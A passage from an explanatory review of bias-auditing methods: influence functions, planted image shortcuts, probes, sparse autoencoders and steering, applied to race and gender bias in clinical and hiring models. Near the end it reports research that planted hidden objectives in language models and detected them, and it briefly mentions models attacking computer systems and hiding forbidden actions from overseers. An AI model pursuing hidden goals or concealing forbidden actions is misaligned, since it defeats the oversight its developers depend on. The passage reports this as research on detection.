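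The theory assumes that training has found the single best set of weights and that the error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of those weights. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes on a small network that violated them.

Koh and Liang's most useful example for a bias audit involves sampling bias. They had hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. A model trained on these data made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The problem was hard to see in the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when they picked a child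 with a wrong prediction and ranked the training records by their influence on it, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records.

This example started from a prediction the researchers knew was wrong. The ranking also couldn't include the 20 missing children, and a reader would need to know about hospitals to see that three returns out of four is implausible.

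Influence functions can also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not. Checking the emails with the most influence on their own predictions found the errors faster than checking at random or by largest training error. Random errors stand out because they disagree with similar cases, but systematic label bias may not. If the model in the hospital example predicts cost perfectly, its training error is zero for every patient, so every gradient and every influence is zero too. The method would flag no records, even though cost understates the needs of everyone in group B.

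Bias usually lies in many records at once, and influence estimates are less accurate for groups of records than for single ones. In the ten-case example, the estimates for the three defaults add up to a fall of 0.063 in the test error, but the error was only 0.045, and removing all three defaults lowers it to zero. Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction that made estimates for groups more accurate in linear models.

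Tracing predictions to training data is now its own field, called training-data attribution. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives outliers and wrong labels as reasons to use it. For bias audits, research from 2025 and 2026 matters mainly because it shows how far to trust the rankings. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for the randomness of training by predicting how the data affect the range of models training could produce. They also derive influence functions without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped (convex), which gives the method a firmer basis for neural networks.

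Language models are harder to audit this way. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies have found influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove training examples or change their weight. An auditor who blames a set of records for a biased output should therefore ask the developer to retrain the model, or at least a smaller one, without those records.

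Another obstacle is that the formula requires access to the model's gradients and training data. *Daunce* (2025) removes the need for gradients and tests its method on OpenAI's GPT models, but an auditor would still need training examples to rank. Even a correct ranking may identify only a row in a file. *Traceprop* (2026) reviews the main attribution tools and finds that none connects to data lineage, the record of where each example came from and how people processed it. Tools that track lineage don't calculate influence.

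### Planted shortcuts

Researchers have often demonstrated explanation methods on shortcuts they already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether the methods also work for someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used three image tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed from a photograph. In each task, they planted a shortcut in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one set of hand X-rays, for instance, every pre-puberty image carried the tag "MGH".

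To verify that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to the chosen class $j$ and counted how many moved there:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+c}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $x^{+c}$ is the image $x$ with shortcut $c$ added. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. A model counted as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

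The team compared explanations from the two kinds of model in three ways:

- For known shortcuts, they took a faulty model's explanation of an image with the shortcut and compared it with an ideal explanation that highlights only the shortcut. High similarity is good.
- For unknown shortcuts, they compared faulty and normal models on ordinary images. High similarity is bad, because a user who sees only such images would have no reason for concern.
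- For false alarms, they compared faulty and normal models on images with the shortcut. High similarity is bad here too, because a normal model would then look faulty.

For feature attribution, the researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals when it calculates the gradient.

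| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the model relied on it. They also tended to highlight it when explaining normal models. The similarity between a normal model's explanation and the ideal explanation for a faulty one ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. Guided Backpropagation was best at showing a known tag and worst on the other two measures, as expected, because it produces much the same picture whatever the model has learned.

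The methods did badly on blur even when the researchers knew about it, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. That result is uncertain, because an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that attributions don't reveal an unknown tag. Guided Backpropagation's similarity score of 0.75 supports this. The other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own scale, so their explanations of faulty and normal models did differ. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how much the explanations of two normal models differ from each other.

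For TCAV, the team defined six clinical concepts from the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, and one more concept for each shortcut. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they tested the shortcut concepts. With only the six clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models. TCAV raised no false alarms. The team also tried a method that cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

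The influence estimates came from a simpler model trained to imitate the network, because such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. When the model was faulty, more of the top-ranked training images for a test image with the shortcut also had the shortcut. An auditor could notice this, but only after choosing such a test image. A common quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. Faulty models scored better on this check, because the shortcut raises the ranking of other images that have it, and those all come from one class.

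### What 200 participants decided

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one group, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

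| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about the shortcuts did not reliably reject faulty models, whichever method they used. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty models.

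The explanations helped the uninformed group somewhat. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating for a faulty model was one point lower than for a normal model, and one point lower than without an explanation. But that median was 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided reviewer may well approve the model. Influence rankings seem to have made people more cautious about every model. The warning also contributed to TCAV's success. The gap between normal and faulty models was one point in both TCAV groups, but the informed group rated both models lower. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, however, and may hide smaller differences.

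### Information that people don't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply published later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than these results suggest. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted shortcut (a small square, a stripe or noise across the image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could tell if explanations from the remaining 60 models came from faulty or normal ones. Its accuracy on this test is the explainer divergence score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

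The hardest images were those without the shortcut and from a class unrelated to it. The table gives the range of accuracy on these images across the three shortcuts. Concept extraction reads a fixed set of concepts from a network's activations.

| Method | Flat shapes | Shapes in 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 59–69% | 98–100% |
| Influential training examples | 71–86% | 62–84% |
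| Concept extraction | 58–65% | 56–64% |

On the 3D scenes, the classifier could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from its heat maps, although Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of a fault in them. Yet the heat maps of faulty and normal models were 0.81 to 0.85 similar by the measure for unknown shortcuts, so high similarity doesn't prove that explanations lack the information needed to identify a faulty model. The measure for known shortcuts also has problems, since heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on it in a toy test, against 1 for perfect ones.

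These results undermine two of Adebayo and colleagues' measures, but they don't contradict the study of participants. Cardozo and colleagues showed that a classifier can find the information after training on explanations from 140 models, each labelled as faulty or not. They trained a separate classifier for each shortcut, so each classifier had, in effect, learned how its shortcut changes an explanation. An auditor who has one model and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut has no such examples. A more demanding test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises models that rely on noise.

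The near-perfect scores may also partly reflect the laboratory setting. All the faulty models for a given shortcut were trained on the same altered data, and a classifier can use any consistent difference between two batches of models. Deployed models differ from one another in many other ways.

### From confirming a suspicion to making a discovery

To confirm a suspicion, an auditor names a possible shortcut and tests whether the model relies on it. If the auditor can add the shortcut to an image, as with a hospital tag, the spurious score shows whether the model relies on it and requires only black-box access, with no explanation method. TCAV is more useful for concepts that are hard to add to an image, such as the gender of a person in a photograph.

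To discover a shortcut, an auditor must come across it and recognise it as one. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected shortcut, for the class associated with it. An auditor who suspects nothing has to find such images by luck. If a share $p$ of images contains the shortcut, the chance that none of $n$ random images contains it is $(1-p)^n$. For example, if a tag appears on 1% of images, an auditor who inspects explanations of 50 random images has a 61% chance of never seeing it.

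Testing a model on data from elsewhere can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause, as the Indiana images did for the pneumonia model. Matched test sets can narrow down the cause. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They paired each fracture image with an image of an unbroken hip from a similar patient. Matching on age and gender left the AUC at 0.76, and adding body mass index, pain and recent falls reduced it to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, the AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. A different team's fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, but that team matched on fewer variables.

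Neither matching nor searching the records for suspicious patterns requires guessing which variable is responsible, but both cover only what the hospital recorded. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 features of patients, scanners and imaging protocols in a breast MRI collection. The two dominant spurious signals were the strength of the scanner's magnet and the orientation of the image. Few auditors would have put either on a list of concepts.

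Auditors often know which protected attribute to check for but can't see the cue that reveals it. For example, neural networks can predict race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team on models that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The team compared attribution maps for the disease with maps for sex and race, and concluded from their alignment that the models used demographic shortcuts. This approach doesn't require anyone to recognise the cue. But two models can use the same part of the brain for different reasons, so overlapping maps are a reason to investigate further but don't prove that the disease model relies on a demographic shortcut.

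Outside data and matching can both miss a shortcut that exists in every hospital. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may do well at new hospitals and still fail untreated patients, who need it most.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to search for such cues. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into separate features, first produces 12,288 features from chest X-rays. The researchers keep the 120 that best separate images with a collapsed lung from the rest, and the language model scores how spurious each one is, without seeing any labels for drains. In one version, its instructions mention tubes and drains, so it is checking for a shortcut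 that people already suspected. In the other, it is told only to judge whether a feature marks something that is not itself evidence of the disease, which is much closer to discovering an unsuspected shortcut. Even then, the language model needs enough medical knowledge to recognise an irrelevant cue, and an auditor would still have to test whether the diagnostic model relies on it.

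## Looking for race and gender inside language models

A language model that screens CVs may infer a candidate's race from a name or a college, even when the CV doesn't state it. An auditor with white-box access can look for traces of this inference in the model's activations. Such traces are fairly easy to find, but the auditor also has to show that they affect the model's decisions.

### Probes and directions

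A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model that several of the studies below use, the list has 3,584 numbers. Each layer works from the previous layer's activations, so any information about a candidate that the model uses must be somewhere in those activations.

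A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from these activations. To read gender from activations $h$, for example, it computes

$$P(\text{woman} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The classifier inside TCAV is a probe of this kind.

Researchers can also skip the training. They run the model on texts about women and on texts about men, average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other:

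$$d = E[h \mid \text{women}] - E[h \mid \text{men}]$$

The result, called a difference of means, is a direction in the space of activations. If $u$ is this direction scaled to length 1, then $h \cdot u$ measures how far a text's activation $h$ lies towards one group.

Neither method shows that the model uses gender. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for gender and one for years of experience, and the model's decisions depend only on experience. A probe can predict gender perfectly from this layer, even though changing the gender activation never changes a decision. A probe may also be detecting something correlated with gender in its training texts, such as experience, just as TCAV's vector for "female" could partly represent kitchens.

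### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of means require someone to choose a concept in advance and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a small extra network that converts a model's activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$\hat h = b + Dz$$

Training minimises

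$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises non-zero entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a feature, but here the word means a number computed inside the model, not an input such as income. Each column of $D$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations.

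Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the list should be mostly zeros because a single sentence contains only a few of the huge number of concepts covered by all the text on the internet. An individual activation in a language model usually responds to several unrelated concepts, while a feature from a sparse autoencoder often responds to just one.

The features come without names, so another language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description. That description can be wrong on a new kind of text. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied a published autoencoder to hospital notes and found that a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs often responded to heart valve replacements.

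An inactive feature doesn't prove that a concept is absent either, because an autoencoder can split one concept across several features or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their October survey of 138 studies. An auditor who finds the "female" feature at zero therefore can't conclude that the model has no information about gender at that point.

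### From correlation to cause

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature or a direction by changing it and checking whether the output changes. Strengthening it is called steering, and setting it to zero is called ablation. Both are counterfactual tests on the activations instead of the inputs.

These tests can go wrong in ways that tests on inputs can't. A simple way to edit a feature is to change $z$ to $z'$ and replace the activations with $b + Dz'$. But this also discards everything that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the output could change even if $z'$ were the same as $z$. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change:

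$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Even a clean edit can create an effect that the unedited model doesn't have. The survey describes a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. In a small version of it, the first of two activations is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the model's output doesn't depend on it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but the output would rise or fall with it if it changed. A woman's activations are therefore $(1, 0)$ and a man's are $(0, 0)$. A researcher replaces the woman's value along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the man's. Her activations become $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the output falls because the second activation has dropped below 0, even though the original model never used gender.

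Ablation can also miss a model's reliance on race or gender. If gender affects the model's decision through two routes, blocking one may not change the decision because the other still works.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace used these tools to look for racial bias in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They ran the models on discharge summaries of patients who described themselves as Black or white, and recorded the highest value that each feature reached in each summary. They then used a regression to select the features that best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the regression could rarely rely on an explicit mention.

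In both models, the best predictor was a feature for African-American ethnicity, with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (0.5 is chance). The feature responded strongly to "Black" and "African-American", and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

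By the standards Lamsiyah and colleagues propose, lists of strongly activating examples are only weak evidence of what a feature means. A better test would be to check whether the feature responds more to "cocaine" than to "heroin" or "alcohol" in otherwise similar notes.

To test for a causal effect, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the race feature $r$:

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest value of any feature for that input and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. None of the reasons that the models gave for their answers mentioned race.

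These effects are large, but it is hard to say how much of them is due to race. If the feature stands for arrests and drug use as well as ethnicity, strengthening it may have the same effect as adding a violent history to the patient's notes. The researchers also replaced the activations with $b + Dz'$, so some of the change could come from reconstruction errors. The small effects of the features for "white" suggest that such errors were not the main cause, but the comparison is imperfect because those features came from later layers. In the middle layers, the features for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". A simpler check would be to write "African-American" or "white" into the same notes and ask the same question about belligerence.

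Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by removing the feature, a method called ablation. They asked the models to invent short case histories, called vignettes, for patients with a given condition, and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared ablation with instructing the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients before | With instruction | With feature removed |
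|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. But a hospital is unlikely to use a model to invent patients, so the researchers also tried more realistic tasks. The models read notes about real hospital stays and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also decided whether to offer pain relief in 100 cases from a published test set where the patient should always receive it. Each case had one version with a Black patient and one with a white patient.

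The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The racial gap is this difference for the Black version minus that for the white version. If the chance of "yes" is 50% for a white patient, a gap of 0.15 means it is 54% for the Black patient, and a gap of 0.51 means it is 62%.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Change in yes-no difference after ablation |
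|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The larger model was less likely to offer pain relief to Black patients, while the smaller one was more likely to.

For these tasks, the researchers removed seven race-related features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one. The last column shows how little this changed the models' answers overall, not how much it shrank the racial gap. The gap fell by 0.05 for uterine fibroids, about a tenth of its original size, and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension, about a sixth. It didn't change in the other three tasks. Removing race features from five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions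 based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, this instruction overcorrected, making "yes" more likely for white patients.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Instructions against bias were much less reliable in a study of hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In a simple version of the test, the racial gaps in interview rates for four open models were at most about two percentage points.

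The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

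Gaps in the study reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting them made little difference. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Auditors can still learn from the result that a model can pass a simple counterfactual test and fail the same test when the prompt is more realistic.

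Finding these gaps required only black-box access. Karvonen and Marks used the activations to remove them, which they could do only in the open models. They took a separate set of synthetic texts that signalled race or gender, and computed the average activations of the two groups at each layer, $r_+$ and $r_-$. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of each activation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $u$. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

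$$b = \tfrac12\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

While the model reads a CV, the edit moves every token's activations $v$ to the midpoint for both race and gender:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d\,\in\,\{\text{race, gender}\}} (v \cdot u_d - b_d)\, u_d$$

Suppose a layer has two activations with equal standard deviations, and their averages are $(4, 5)$ for texts with Black-sounding names and $(1, 1)$ for texts with white-sounding names. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which gives the unit vector $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The group averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along this direction, with a midpoint of 3.9. A new CV with activations $(5, 2)$ lies at 4.6, so the edit subtracts $0.7u$ to move it to the midpoint, leaving $(4.58, 1.44)$. The same edit moves both group averages to $(2.5, 3)$. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work showing that no linear probe can recover the group once the averages coincide. When the standard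 deviations differ, as they do in real models, the averages may not coincide exactly.

Moving activations to the midpoint changes them less than removing the direction. In the example, removal would put every CV at 0, outside the range between the two group averages. Karvonen and Marks found that removal, though simpler, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the midpoint edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to measure any loss of general ability.

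| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A loss of 3.7 points might matter to a company that also uses Gemma-3 12B for other work. In settings without bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also helped to explain a gap between candidates from different colleges. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Changing only the college can't show whether race or something else, such as prestige, caused this. But an edit using a race direction derived from unrelated synthetic texts greatly reduced the gap, which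 suggests that race was a large part of the reason. This is not conclusive, because the direction may also include other things associated with race in those texts.

### Why one edit worked and the other did not

The two studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but one difference is the method. A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the groups, while a set of seven or nine features omits whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct or assigned to other features. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey cites a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, where a difference of means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on the features of a sparse autoencoder. But the two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

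The choice of layers may matter too. Karvonen and Marks edited every token in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace edited one layer and then five. If an edit leaves any trace of race in the activations, later layers can recover the patient's race from it. The five-layer edit failed, which makes it less likely that editing a few more layers would have been enough, but editing all of them might still have helped.

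Race is also easier to separate from relevant facts in hiring than in medicine. A candidate's name is unrelated to programming skill, so a model can still judge a CV without the racial information in the name. In medicine, some conditions are more common in certain groups, and a model may represent race and those conditions together. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in realistic notes than in invented vignettes. Removing the clinical concepts as well could make the model worse at diagnosis. They also point out that an auditor would then have to decide whether an active clinical concept is a proxy for race, which is the kind of question the auditor was using the tool to answer.

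Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, provide some evidence about how race and gender are mixed with other information. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names and professions with demographic groups. They then removed features from a sparse autoencoder, aiming to stop the model from linking professions with race or gender while keeping its ability to recognise which names are common in which group. They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and an even split across groups.

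Removing the features that most affected the model's answers about names reduced gender bias by 6.1% and race bias by 34.2%. Name recognition improved by 0.8% for gender and fell by 2.1% for race. Another way of choosing which features to remove raised race bias by more than 95%, and a third reduced the accuracy of matching names with races by 14.5% while barely reducing bias. Gender results were more consistent, and Shan and Mueller conclude that race is more entangled than gender with the model's ability to recognise groups.

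Sparse autoencoders can reduce racial bias in one of the models that Ahsan and Wallace used, at least in a word-matching task. Shan and Mueller selected the top 100 features in each layer, far more than seven or nine. Many had no obvious connection with race or gender but responded to formal language and technical terms, which the researchers interpret as stand-ins for stereotypes about competence. Ahsan and Wallace would have missed such features because they chose features whose descriptions mentioned race or ethnicity.

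Methods that don't use autoencoders can also fall short. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier study in which Nguyen and Tan removed race-related information directly from the activations of two small models. This reduced bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

Plain instructions may have produced different results in the two studies simply because the clinical prompts contained a patient's notes and one short question, with none of the background that stopped the instructions from working in the hiring study. Adding a hospital's own guidelines to the clinical prompts might make the instructions fail there too. Running the midpoint edit on the clinical notes and feature removal on the CVs would show how much of the difference between the studies' results comes from the method and how much from the task.

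### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in tests unrelated to bias. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare them with.

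Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training examples, so the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that these tests used autoencoders for the wrong task. In each test, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect or control it. Autoencoders are at a disadvantage in detection because their features contain less information than the activations they came from. For control, the alternative to steering is prompting, which works well because developers train models to follow instructions. Autoencoders should be more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, because they supply a long list of candidates to search.

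In one example of such a discovery, researchers used an autoencoder to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage. In another, they looked for features of chatbot answers that predict which answers human raters prefer, and found that raters often preferred toxic ones.

For a bias audit, this suggests using different tools for a protected attribute and for its unknown proxies. To check whether a model relies on gender, an auditor can swap names on CVs or train a probe. An autoencoder might help to find a proxy that nobody thought of, such as career breaks for childcare. The auditor can then add or remove career breaks in real CVs and count how many decisions change. Peng and colleagues stress this second step because it does not depend on the autoencoder. If the feature was misleading, the test will show it.

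The cocaine and incarceration examples support this view. Ahsan and Wallace started with a known attribute, race, and found associations they hadn't specified. When they used the same features to reduce bias in realistic tasks, an instruction did better.

But the division between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain all the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to find spurious correlations and faulty data, which are discovery tasks that auditors care about. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple alternatives achieved similar results. An auditor who uses an autoencoder to look for proxies should therefore also try a simpler method, such as listing the words that best predict the model's decisions.

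Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion in a different way. They separate four questions that studies often mix together: whether an autoencoder recovers the right structure, whether the descriptions of its features are accurate, whether the model uses those features, and whether the features are useful for a task. Answering yes to one doesn't mean the answer to another is yes. For instance, a feature can be useful for steering the model even if its description is wrong. Some common interpretability scores were also about as high for models with random weights, which have learned nothing, as for trained models.

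For a concept known in advance, the survey recommends a well-tuned probe for prediction and a direction in the activations for control. It describes an autoencoder as more worthwhile when researchers can reuse the same list of features for many questions.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Reuse is difficult when each new model needs its own autoencoder and a new set of descriptions. A single autoencoder also gives an auditor no way to tell whether a feature is peculiar to one model or common to most. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a shared library of features. They train one sparse autoencoder on the activations of several models at once and describe its features once. For a new model, they run the reference models on the same text to obtain the shared features $z_A$, and fit only a linear map $D_\star$ from these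 to the new model's activations $h_\star$. The part that the map can't reproduce is the residual:

$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A$$

A second, smaller autoencoder then looks for features in the residual, which contains whatever the new model doesn't share with the others.

Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen models, each time with a library of 65,536 features built from four other models. They trained three hidden objectives into each model, including promoting an invented dessert brand and defending the ancient theory that planets move on circles within circles. The feature for the hidden objective ranked first in the residual in all six runs. On Mistral, the best-matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th, and the best match from a method that compares two models ranked 9th. Suppressing the six most relevant residual directions cut the rate at which the models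 pursued the objectives from 100% to zero.

This was easier than finding an unsuspected bias, because the researchers trained the second autoencoder on answers that already showed the hidden objective and ranked features by how much more active they were in those answers than in ordinary ones. An auditor who read those answers might have noticed the dessert brand without an autoencoder.

In a test without a planted objective, the residual of the Qwen model contained features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. Suppressing them reduced law-and-order framing in its answers about social issues from 100% to 42%, and hardly affected its answers about unrelated subjects such as mathematics and cooking. Wu and Che present this as a finding about Qwen relative to the four reference models, all trained in the West. With different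 reference models, the same features might have counted as normal.

That dependence on the reference models is a serious limitation for bias audits. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may well have the same racial stereotypes. A stereotype that all the reference models share will not stand out in the residual. The auditor would have to look for it among the shared features, where it would look like a normal feature of language models.

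### What the laboratories now prioritise

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less ambitious about explaining their models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team described a move from reverse-engineering whole networks towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how they work together. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

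One reason is that newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Auditors and developers who rely on a model's text may therefore miss more, which makes methods that read activations more valuable. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions.

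These priorities concern misbehaving models more than biased ones, but Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on finding out which contextual factors drove a model's decision. A bias auditor likewise needs to know whether a name or a college on a CV influenced the decision. Anthropic has had more success translating activations into ordinary text than fully explaining how a model works, and it already uses monitors based on such translations. The team doesn't yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

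## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

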